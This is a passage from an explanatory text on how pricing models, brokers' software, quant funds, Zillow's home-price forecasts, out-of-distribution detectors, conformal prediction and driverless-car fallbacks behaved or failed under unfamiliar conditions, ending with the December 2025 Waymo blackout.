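Here F is the futures price, dF is a small change in it, dW is a random shock, and σ and σ_N are the volatilities. In Black's model the changes shrink in proportion to the price, so the price never reaches zero. The option formula also uses the logarithm of F/K, where K is the price at which the option lets its owner buy or sell. The logarithm is undefined when K is positive and F is negative. Bachelier's formula uses the difference F − K, which can have either sign.

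Suppose the futures price is $10 and σ_N is $20 a year. Over one month the standard deviation is $20 × √(1/12), or $5.77, so $0 is 1.73 standard deviations below the futures price. In Bachelier's model, the price has a 4% chance of being negative a month later, and the right to sell oil for $0 on that date is worth about 10 cents a barrel. In Black's model, both the chance of a negative price and the value of the option are zero.

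But a model that permits negative prices may still give them almost no probability. With the same $20 volatility, a typical daily move is about $1.26, and Monday's fall of $55.90 was more than 40 times as large. Bachelier's model would not have predicted the fall, though it let software value options afterward.

On 8 April, CME Clearing (2020) told its members that it had a tested plan for negative prices. If any month's oil contract settled between $8 and $11, CME Clearing might switch its options from the existing models to Bachelier's. If one settled below $8, it would switch with a day's notice. It already used Bachelier's model for options on the difference between two prices, which is often negative.

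The exchange gave notice on Tuesday and switched models on Wednesday 22 April, two days after the negative price (CME Clearing, *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model*, 2020). The contract had gone from well above $11 on Friday to far below zero on Monday without settling anywhere in between. The trigger depended on prices falling gradually enough to give a warning, much as portfolio insurers in 1987 had depended on being able to sell at every price on the way down. Even so, the exchange needed only two days because it had a tested replacement. It returned to its earlier models on 31 August (CME Clearing, *Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology*, 2020).

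Martin and Birchall (2020), in *Black to Negative*, criticised the rush to Bachelier's model. They thought the delivery mechanism had failed and Black's model worked well most of the time. Choi and colleagues describe a compromise that applies Black's model to the price plus a fixed amount. Adding $50, for instance, allows prices down to −$50. But somebody has to choose the amount, and before April 2020 few people would have chosen one large enough.

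### A broker whose software rejected the price

Interactive Brokers, a US firm with many individual customers, did not have its systems ready for prices below zero in time. Its customers held contracts that paid out in cash according to the price of the May contract. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021) describes two faults, both caused by assuming that prices stay above zero. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

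The first was in the price feed, which rejected negative prices as errors. A filter like this normally catches typing mistakes, but on 20 April it threw away the true price. Customers could not see how far the price had fallen or place orders to sell below zero. The firm's credit system did not receive the negative prices either, so it overvalued the accounts and did not close positions whose owners could no longer cover their losses.

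The second fault was in the deposit that customers needed before buying. The software required $8,462.50 per contract or the contract's full value, whichever was less. That cap is reasonable if a price can't go below zero, because a buyer can then lose no more than the contract is worth. When oil reached $1 a barrel, a customer could buy a 1,000-barrel contract with a $1,000 deposit, and would have lost $38,630 on it by the close. Customers could open more than three times as many contracts as the normal deposit would have allowed.

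Their losses exceeded $82.57 million. Interactive Brokers compensated 272 customers and paid a penalty of $1.75 million. It had seen the exchange's warnings and had begun testing new code but had not deployed it. Afterwards it stopped customers from opening positions in such contracts during their last five trading days. This limit applies at any price and keeps customers out of the period when a shortage of storage matters most.

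### Quantitative funds that lost and gained

Quantitative funds choose investments with computer models, usually fitted to past prices. In March 2020 US stocks fell fast enough to halt trading on four days, then recovered unusually quickly. The results below come mainly from two Bloomberg articles, *Renaissance, Two Sigma See Losses as Quant Giants Navigate Chaos* (2020) and *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm's Rotten Run of Results*. The figure for Medallion comes from Institutional Investor.

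| Fund | Period in 2020 | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance Medallion | Full year | +76% |
| Renaissance Institutional Equities | Full year | −19% |
| Renaissance Institutional Diversified Global Equities | Full year | −31% |
| Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha | Full year | −32% |
| D.E. Shaw Oculus | To October | +23% |
| D.E. Shaw Composite | To October | about +15% |
| Two Sigma Spectrum | To mid-November | +5% |
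| Two Sigma Absolute Return Macro | To October | −23% |
| AQR Equity Market Neutral | To mid-November | −19% |
| Average of 480 quantitative funds | To October | about −1% |

The average fund lost very little, although such averages can look too good if funds that close drop out of the data. Renaissance and Two Sigma each had funds that gained and funds that lost, so reliance on past data does not by itself explain which funds lost money. Renaissance's Medallion fund, open only to the firm's current and former partners, gained 9.9% in March, Institutional Investor reported. Medallion is much smaller than the firm's other funds and reportedly trades much faster, which may have let its models adjust sooner. Renaissance keeps its methods secret, so outsiders can't test this explanation.

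Renaissance told clients that its other funds had too little protection against falling prices in March and then too much from April to June, because their models had "overcompensated". The figures for its largest outside fund, Institutional Equities, fit this account. The fund lost 14% in the first quarter, less than the market's fall of almost 20%. It ended the year down 19%, so it must have lost about another 6% from April to December, while the S&P 500 gained 47%.

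Renaissance's clients asked for at least $5 billion back between December 2020 and early February 2021. The firm replied that, according to its model, results this bad should occur occasionally in a record as long as its own. That may be true, but one bad year isn't enough to tell whether the results were bad luck under a sound model or due to a permanent change in conditions.

Kahn (2021), in *The 'stonks' market caught the A.I. algorithms off guard, too*, reports on an index of 16 funds that let AI make most of their trading decisions. The index fell 3.4% in January 2021, its worst month, when small investors drove up the prices of stocks such as GameStop. A few funds that lost more than 10% accounted for most of the fall. But a study from May 2020 had found that AI-driven funds returned 34% over the previous three years, compared with 12% for all hedge funds. An investor could reasonably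 accept some bad months for such a return, as long as none was bad enough to close the fund.

### Zillow's home-buying losses

Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes in 2018. Its Zillow Offers business bought homes from owners, repaired them and resold them, so it had to predict what a home would sell for several months later. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

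The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow at first blamed its difficulties on a shortage of workers. On 2 November Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million. Chief executive Rich Barton said home prices had been far harder to forecast than the company expected.

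Investors who sued Zillow gave a different explanation, alleging that in spring 2021 the model underestimated how fast prices were rising, so Zillow's offers were too low and it missed its targets for buying homes. They say managers then started "Project Ketchup", which added an average of 4% to 8% to offers, taking them above what the algorithm and the company's pricing analysts recommended. Zillow also allegedly cut what it paid for repairs, contractors refused the work, and unsold homes piled up. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington set out these claims in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022), an order that let most of the case proceed but did not decide whether the claims were true.

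A rough calculation suggests that the additions could have had a large effect. The $304 million reduction comes to about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. On that basis, it had overpaid by about 8%, close to the top of the alleged range. But if the model's estimates were too low in the spring, the additions partly corrected an error, and Zillow overpaid because it kept making them after price growth slowed.

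Buying homes also makes a model's errors more expensive than its average accuracy suggests, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Suppose half of all offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If owners accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, the company overpays by 2.5% on average for the homes it buys. A test on all homes would not reveal this, because the high and low errors would cancel out.

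Zillow argued in court that it had claimed only to be making "progress" with its pricing models. It also argued that press and analyst reports had disclosed its forecasting difficulties seven times (Real Estate News, 2026, *Heavy-hitters back Zillow's SCOTUS petition in securities case*). On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). Later that month, Zillow agreed to settle the case for $212.5 million, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M*. If the court approves the settlement, there will be no trial to establish what went wrong.

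Zillow's forecasting model and the way the company used it probably both contributed to its losses. Opendoor, a larger rival, kept buying homes and lost $1.4 billion in 2022 as the housing market weakened, so Zillow was not the only company with a forecasting problem. But Zillow's managers chose how many homes to buy knowing that the forecasts were unreliable, and the loss from a given percentage error grows in proportion to the number of homes bought.

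### What helped

Recent data help when new conditions last longer than it takes to measure them. Suppose weekly bookings on an air route fall from 100 to 30. Four weeks later, the average for the past year is still about 95, while the average for the last four weeks is 30, which is correct. If bookings then jump to 80, the long average is wrong by 15 and the short one by 50. Renaissance's outside funds had trouble with this kind of reversal, and Zillow may have too. In June 2021, shortly before price growth slowed, Zillow changed its published home valuations to respond faster to market trends.

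Excluding a period is safest when its data don't measure what the model needs, as with bookings on a cancelled flight. Excluding data from the whole pandemic is riskier because it assumes that people will return to their old habits. Amadeus's compromise and Google's decision to give more weight to recent traffic both depend on somebody judging which old patterns still hold.

People can also adjust a model's output by hand when they know something the data do not yet show. An airline analyst, for example, may know that a border is about to reopen. The alleged additions to Zillow's offers were first based on similar knowledge, that prices were rising faster than the model predicted. But managers also had a purchasing target to meet, which gave them a reason to keep the additions even if the market no longer justified them.

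Switching a system off requires something to take its place. Michigan's nurses and doctors could manage without the sepsis alerts, but a broker can't stop valuing its customers' accounts while they hold contracts. CME had a second model tested and ready by 8 April, but Interactive Brokers was still testing its replacement code on the day its customers needed it.

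## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and falling back safely

A tested replacement is useful only if the system switches to it in time. In April 2020 people decided when to switch. Nurses complained about the sepsis alerts, and the oil exchange's staff chose the day to change models. A driverless car or a trading program may have less than a second to switch, so its designers need software that recognises unfamiliar conditions and a safe action for that software to trigger.

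### Confidence as a warning sign

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each input looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. A classifier usually converts its raw scores into a probability for each category using the softmax function, and the detector raises an alarm when the largest probability is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested this idea on images, text and speech. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

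Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so ranking inputs by confidence gave an AUROC of 90%. The method did worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar ones. For a program trained to label parts of speech in Wall Street Journal articles, the AUROC was 80% on tweets and 61% on blog posts.

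Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that confidence measures how easily a model can choose between its known categories, not whether the input belongs to any of them. A photograph of a dog on a sofa is familiar, but a model may have low confidence in its label because the picture fits more than one category. A cat-and-dog classifier may label an aeroplane with high confidence if the aeroplane happens to have whatever feature separates dogs from cats. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures. On average, the confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

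### Distance from the training examples

Before a network gives its answer, it reduces the input to a list of numbers called features, 2,048 of them in ResNet-50. A distance-based detector compares a new input's features with those of the training examples. One version measures the distance to the nearest few examples. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category:

D² = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

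Here z is the new input's features, μ_c is the average for category c, and Σ describes how the features vary together within categories. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest category average.

The weakness is that a network learns only the features its original task requires. Li and colleagues trained one to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used this distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was only 54%, because the training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats. Other features are irrelevant to detection and add noise to the distance. When the researchers used the unfamiliar pictures to select the most useful features, the AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But features chosen for one kind of unfamiliar picture made the detector worse at finding others, and in practice nobody has the unfamiliar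 pictures beforehand.

The best detector also depends on the network. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compared 16 existing detectors and a new one on five combinations of network and training data. The table gives some of the results for four of these combinations, averaged over eight collections of unfamiliar pictures. ViT and Swin are transformers, a newer type of network than ResNet.

| Detector | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | Swin, ImageNet |
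|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 78% | 79% | 80% | 85% |
| Nearest neighbours | 82% | 73% | 45% | 84% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 66% | 64% | 77% | 88% |
| ComboOOD (the two distances combined) | 88% | 77% | 71% | 82% |
| CORE | 82% | 87% | 84% | 91% |

The nearest-neighbour detector did worse than guessing on ViT, partly because it had only about 1% of ImageNet's training pictures for comparison. With all of them, it reached 78%. CORE splits the features into a part that determines the classifier's confidence and a part the classifier doesn't use. In familiar pictures, the unused part tends to point in a direction typical of the category. CORE adds a score for this to a score for confidence, so a picture that passes one check may still fail the other. CORE had the highest average AUROC of the 17 detectors, 85%, but at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, it also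 accepted an average of 59% of unfamiliar ones.

Such rankings of detectors may not hold in other domains. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors in 17 domains and found that Mahalanobis distance had the best average result but failed badly on ImageNet. It also found that one supposedly unfamiliar picture in a standard test was a copy of an ImageNet picture. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces a detector's AUROC of 33% to a similar mistake, in which the training data included the "unfamiliar" category. After the category was properly removed, the same detector scored 91%.

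### Density and the house numbers

A third approach is to model the familiar data directly. A density model estimates p(x), roughly how often inputs like x occur, and the detector flags inputs where p(x) is low. This seems closest to the meaning of "unfamiliar", and before 2018 many researchers expected it to be safer than relying on a classifier's confidence.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that density models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle pictures, gave a higher density to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures. One model needed an average of 3.46 bits per color value for new CIFAR-10 pictures and 2.39 for house-number pictures, where fewer bits mean higher density. Each picture has 3,072 color values, so the average difference corresponds to a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high.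 A model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 pictures a lower density.

A biased coin helps explain how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. But anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a different coin, because ordinary sequences contain about 600 heads. A detector that flags only improbable sequences would accept it. Such a detector can accept house-number pictures for a similar reason, because they are smoother and less varied than photographs of animals.

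The obvious fix is to flag inputs with unusually high densities as well as those with unusually low ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposed such a test, but it failed when a model trained on faces was shown CIFAR pictures, because the two sets of images had overlapping densities. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes another method, which uses the ratio between a text's probability under a general language model and its probability under a copy trained further on familiar texts. Simple texts are probable under both models, so the ratio largely cancels out the effect of simplicity. The general model roughly represents the unfamiliar texts that might arrive, and the method's accuracy depends on how well it represents them.

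### Why no detector works for everything

Fang (2022) showed in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no single method can learn to detect unfamiliar data in every setting. A detector learns only from familiar data, but the best detector also depends on what the unfamiliar data look like. Suppose 10% of a machine's normal temperature readings lie between 60°C and 70°C. If a fault always produces readings in that range, a detector should flag the range and accept some false alarms. If a fault produces only readings above 100°C, flagging the range causes nothing but false alarms. The normal readings are identical in both cases, so a method that learns only from them will build the same detector for both, and that detector will be wrong for at least one.

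That argument depends on an overlap between normal and faulty readings. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can be impossible even without an overlap, however much data the method collects. Any finite set of readings has gaps, and the readings alone don't show whether a gap belongs to normal operation or to a fault. They also found conditions that make detection possible. If a designer knows that faulty readings are always more than 5°C away from any normal one, the detector can accept everything within 5°C of a previous normal reading and flag the rest. It will never accept a fault, and its false alarms become rarer as normal readings accumulate. The designer can say in advance how many readings are needed to make false alarms rare only if normal readings stay within a known range.

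These are worst-case theorems, and detectors often do well on images that are plainly different from the training data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the 2022 work, supports this for images with clearly different subjects and styles, but concludes that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Choosing a detector therefore means guessing how new conditions will differ from the training data.

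Developers can add a category for "anything else" and train the system on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The network then identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. A related method trains a network to give low-confidence answers for a broad set of outside pictures. This improved detection in most of their tests, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of the familiar pictures, such as blurred ones, which the network should still have classified.

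### Why most alarms are false

A detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar cases are rare, because AUROC does not depend on how often they occur. Suppose one case in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar cases and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. Among 100,000 cases, it would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and flag 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, would be correct.

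The general formula, as *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives it, is

share of alarms that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the share of cases that are unfamiliar, TPR is the share of those the detector catches, and FPR is the share of ordinary cases it flags. For half the alarms to be right in the example above, the detector could flag only about one ordinary case in 1,050.

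Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that looks for intruders in computer networks. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), false-alarm rates had improved only slightly two decades later. The same arithmetic applies to newer systems. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a detector for failures by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. At least 97% of its alarms were correct, but 87% of the test runs were failures. At a setting that flags 10% of successful runs, 25% of its alarms would be correct if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did.

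A low share of correct alarms is tolerable if responding costs little. By the cost-loss rule from the first section, an alarm that is correct 2% of the time justifies an action that costs less than 2% of the loss it would prevent. Slowing down for a few seconds may meet that condition, but calling out an engineer probably does not.

Waiting for repeated alarms also helps when unfamiliar conditions last. If errors on successive cases were independent, three alarms in a row would occur in 86% of unfamiliar stretches and about 0.01% of ordinary ones. If one stretch in 1,000 were unfamiliar, 87% of these triple alarms would be correct. But a shadow that causes an error in one camera frame will probably cause one in the next, so the improvement is smaller, and the system loses time while it waits.

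### Leaving some cases unanswered

A system can also decline to answer when it is unsure and pass the case to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction and judge it by coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and by the error rate on those cases. Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 scans and makes 16 mistakes on the 800 it is most confident about and 60 on the other 200. If it answers every case, its error rate is 7.6%. If it answers only the 800, its error rate is 2%, and staff have to read the other 200 scans.

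This trade-off depends on the classifier being less confident where it makes more mistakes. Suppose 100 of the 800 accepted scans now come from a new machine, and the classifier is confident about all of them but wrong about half. It makes 50 mistakes on these and about 14 on the other 700, so its error rate rises to 8%. Coverage is still 80%, and the staff notice nothing. In the tests of fragile loan and census predictions described earlier, Cenacchi and colleagues found that the best ordinary score had an AUROC of only 51% for picking out the fragile cases.

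A decision system is safer if it has an explicit way to refuse the available options. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sends court letters to the right unit of a public legal office. At each level of the organisation chart, the options can include "none of these". At the top level, that answer sends the letter to a person for sorting. Lower down, it leaves the letter with the unit already reached. The program also rates the fit of each option separately, because even the best option available may fit poorly. The published evidence so far consists only of small tests on public and invented data and a first trial on real documents.

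Software can also check a method's assumptions before an analyst uses it. *Causal-Audit* (Ruiz, Arana-Catania and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks time series for trends, gaps and other problems before an analyst searches them for causes. On artificial datasets, the program recommended no method in 78% of the cases with severe problems. It still recommended one in the other 22%, even though the researchers had designed the problems themselves.

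Someone also has to handle the cases that the system refuses to decide. Staff who can read 200 scans a day may manage well until a shock doubles the number of unfamiliar cases, which is likely to happen when they are busiest.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a range to any forecasting model's prediction, and that range should contain the true value a chosen share of the time. For example, a navigation app could give a range for each predicted trip time that should contain the actual time on 90% of trips.

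1. Fit the model on some past trips and set aside 99 others.
2. For each of the 99, calculate the error, the absolute difference between the predicted and actual time.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 12 minutes.
4. For a new trip, report the prediction plus or minus 12 minutes.

This works because the new trip's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This is true even if the model is bad or the errors do not follow a bell curve, although a bad model will produce a wide range.

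It does require the trips to be exchangeable, meaning that any reordering of the 100 trips would have been just as probable. An evacuation breaks this assumption because the new trip differs systematically from the other 99. Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all trips. If one trip in ten is at night, the range could contain the true time on 94% of daytime trips but only 54% of night trips.

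A detector's alarm threshold can be set so that only a chosen share of normal runs should trigger it. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) does this to detect robot failures, but it had only a few tens of runs for setting the threshold and describes its stated false-alarm rate as indicative. The rate also applies only while normal runs remain similar to those used to set the threshold.

### Adjusting the range during a shift

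Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the exchangeability requirement by adjusting the range after each outcome:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the miss rate the user wants, and α(t) is the working value at step t. Lowering α(t) widens the range. The term err(t) is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. If α is 10% and γ is 0.005, the value used in their experiments, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes offset one miss, so α(t) settles only when about one step in ten is a miss.

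Gibbs and Candès proved that the average miss rate over the first T steps differs from α by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

The result holds for data from any process. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses it in safety checks on controllers that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, where successive moments are not exchangeable.

With a target miss rate of 10% and γ at 0.005, the gap between the actual and target miss rates over T days is at most 181/T. This puts the miss rate within 10 percentage points of the target after about seven years of daily trading data, and within one point after 72 years. For the first 200 days, the limit is too loose to rule out a miss every day. The method usually does much better than the proof guarantees.

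The method is weakest at the start of a shock, because the first day's range reflects only earlier outcomes and the update can't help until after the first miss. If the new errors are larger than all the old ones and the list of old errors stays fixed, α(t) takes 23 misses in a row to fall from 0.1 to below zero. The range then becomes infinitely wide and certain to contain the answer. Those 23 misses take about a month for a daily forecast, or 2.3 seconds for a camera system that checks ten outcomes a second. The adjustment takes longer when outcomes arrive late. Zillow, for example, had to wait months to learn what a house would sell for.

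Ranges can also have the correct average coverage and still be useless. A forecaster that gave an infinite range on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would cover the true value exactly 90% of the time.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily volatility for 12 stocks and showed results for four where a fixed setting had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008. The adaptive version's coverage differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain. But they measured coverage over 500-day periods, in which 23 misses in a row would lower it by less than five percentage points. The test is therefore weak evidence about how the method performs in the first weeks of a crisis, though it is good evidence that the method recovers.

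Later methods are designed to recover faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes the need to know the size of the shift in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also recalculates past errors using the updated model's predictions. In a simulation with an abrupt change after step 250, its ranges contained the true value 90.5% of the time and were 2.9 units wide on average. Four other versions reached 91% to 96% with ranges 3.9 to 6.3 units wide. All of these methods still have to observe some misses before they can adapt.

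### Drift tests over a moving window

A drift test uses a batch of recent cases instead of one at a time, so it can reveal a change even when the detector is wrong about many individual cases. If a detector normally flags 5% of cases, a window of the last 100 cases contains five flags on average, and only about 0.4% of windows contain 12 or more. An operator might therefore investigate at 12. If conditions change and the detector starts flagging 30% of cases, each new case adds 0.25 flags to the window on average, so the count goes from five to 12 after about 28 cases.

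The length of the window determines which changes the test can find.

| Window | Investigate at | Cases needed if flags rise from 5% to 30% | Chance of noticing a lasting rise to 8%, per full window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases | 12 flags | about 28 | about 10% |
| 1,000 cases | 70 flags | about 80 | about 90% |

Many operators run both. They also have to account for how often they check. A system that handles 10,000 cases a day fills 100 separate windows of 100 cases, so a threshold with a 0.4% false-alarm rate will produce a false alarm every two or three days.

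A control system has to weigh delay against false alarms too. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. The detectors easily found corrupted sensor readings. The detector that did best when the craft began to respond differently to its controls was slower, and a lander may crash before a slow test has enough data. None of these tests will find a concept shift that leaves the inputs looking normal, as the empty streets in Los Angeles did.

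### Handing control to something simpler

One established design, the Simplex architecture, does not need to determine whether an input is familiar. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s. An advanced controller runs the machine and may be too complicated to verify. A simpler controller performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in any of a known set of states. A monitor hands control to the simpler controller before the machine can leave that set.

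Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its simple controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared. The monitor checks every tenth of a second. In the worst case, the advanced controller accelerates at 3 metres per second squared until the next check. The car then moves 2 metres and reaches 20.3 metres per second, from which braking takes 20.3²/(2 × 5), or 41.2 metres. The monitor must therefore take over whenever an obstacle is within about 43 metres, whatever the advanced controller is doing and however unfamiliar the scene is.

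The guarantee depends on the assumptions behind the calculation. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 84 metres to stop, and a monitor that still assumes 43 will act too late. The car must also detect the obstacle. If both controllers rely on the same camera and it misses a pedestrian, the verified controller will not brake. The New York firms whose two telephone lines ran through one building in 2001 had the same problem. Simplex works best when engineers understand the physics well and the monitor has its own sensors.

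A simpler safeguard is to declare the conditions a system is designed for, the kind of scope rule that would have helped MYCIN. Driverless-car engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, which covers roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A car can check its position against a map and its speed against a limit without a learned detector.

A limit such as "no heavy fog" can be hard to check, because the system needs a sensor that can measure fog, and that sensor may itself rely on a learned model. Limits also cover only the conditions that somebody thought to list, so a car driving at 30 miles an hour on a dry road in daylight may be within every limit while heading into a wildfire.

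### When stopping is dangerous

When a driverless car leaves the conditions it was designed for or detects a fault, it should reach a minimal-risk state, a stable condition in which a crash is as unlikely as circumstances allow. This usually means stopping in the safest place the car can reach. A hard shoulder is safer than a traffic lane, and a lane is safer than a railway crossing.

Whether a car should stop depends partly on how reliable the alarm is. Suppose that in truly unfamiliar conditions the car has a 10% chance of crashing if it carries on and a 3% chance if it slows down. Suppose also that, in any conditions, the chance of another vehicle hitting it is 0.5% if it stops in a motorway lane and 0.02% if it slows down.

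| Action after an alarm | Crash risk if 2% of alarms are right | Crash risk if 50% of alarms are right |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.20% | 5.00% |
| Slow down | 0.08% | 1.52% |
| Stop in the lane | 0.50% | 0.50% |

Stopping at every alarm is the most dangerous of the three options when the car uses the detector from the base-rate example. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why designers often prefer a graded response, in which the car first slows, then searches for a place to pull over, and stops in the lane only if the evidence becomes strong.

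Some systems have no safe way to stop. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, so its fallback must be a simpler way of flying. A ventilator that switches itself off can kill the patient. Closing the stock markets in 2001 was reasonable, but it left investors unable to sell for four trading days.

Stopping can be safe for one machine but harmful when hundreds do it together. If faults are independent, a fleet might have one or two cars stopped at a time, and other drivers can go around them. A shared cause can stop many cars at once and block the roads that fire engines and ambulances need, as when driverless cars halted in San Francisco during a blackout in December 2025. Operators therefore have to test the fallback with much of the fleet using it at the same time, and estimate how many people they would need to get the cars moving again.

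## Driverless cars and general-purpose models in unfamiliar situations

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had hundreds of cars in the affected area. The cars had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops, as human drivers should. But by the evening, many of them were standing still at junctions and in traffic lanes.

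### The power cut of 20 December 2025

Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power. At first the cars coped. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But when a car's system was uncertain about a dark junction, it sent a remote worker a request to confirm that the car could cross, and waited for the answer. The worker advises the car on the safest action but doesn't drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

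Waymo (2026) wrote in a filing to a California regulator that these requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park the cars or return them to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates how often slow replies left a car stuck.

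*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked from 6 to 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another was in the way of firefighters arriving at the burning substation. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline during another emergency without getting an effective response.

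Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo blamed the number of requests, and Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how many remote workers it had for each car or how long its cars had blocked traffic. Outsiders therefore can't check its explanation in detail, but it fits the timing, since the cars had managed for several hours before the requests piled up.

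### Why help for ordinary days ran out

As an invented example, suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes a worker one minute. That makes 400 requests an hour, and ten workers can handle 600. If the cars ask independently, about seven requests arrive in an average minute, and 20 or more arrive in the same minute only about once a month, so the staff appear to have plenty of time to spare.

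Suppose each car asks for help three times an hour during a blackout. The 800 cars would then make 2,400 requests an hour, four times what the workers can handle. After ten minutes, more than 230 cars are waiting. The queue keeps growing until only 200 cars are still driving, because 200 cars make 600 requests an hour, which is the most the workers can handle. The other 600 cars wait an average of an hour each.

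| Situation | Requests per hour if no car had to wait | Cars waiting at once | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 10 workers | 400 | about 7 | about 1 minute |
| Blackout, 10 workers | 2,400 | 600 | 60 minutes |
| Blackout, 20 workers | 2,400 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| Blackout, 10 workers, cars ask 80% less often | 480 | about 10 | just over 1 minute |

Doubling the staff still leaves half the fleet waiting, while greatly reducing requests for help almost eliminates the queue. Planning for ordinary days wrongly treats cars' requests as independent of one another, much as some mortgage models treated borrowers' defaults as independent.

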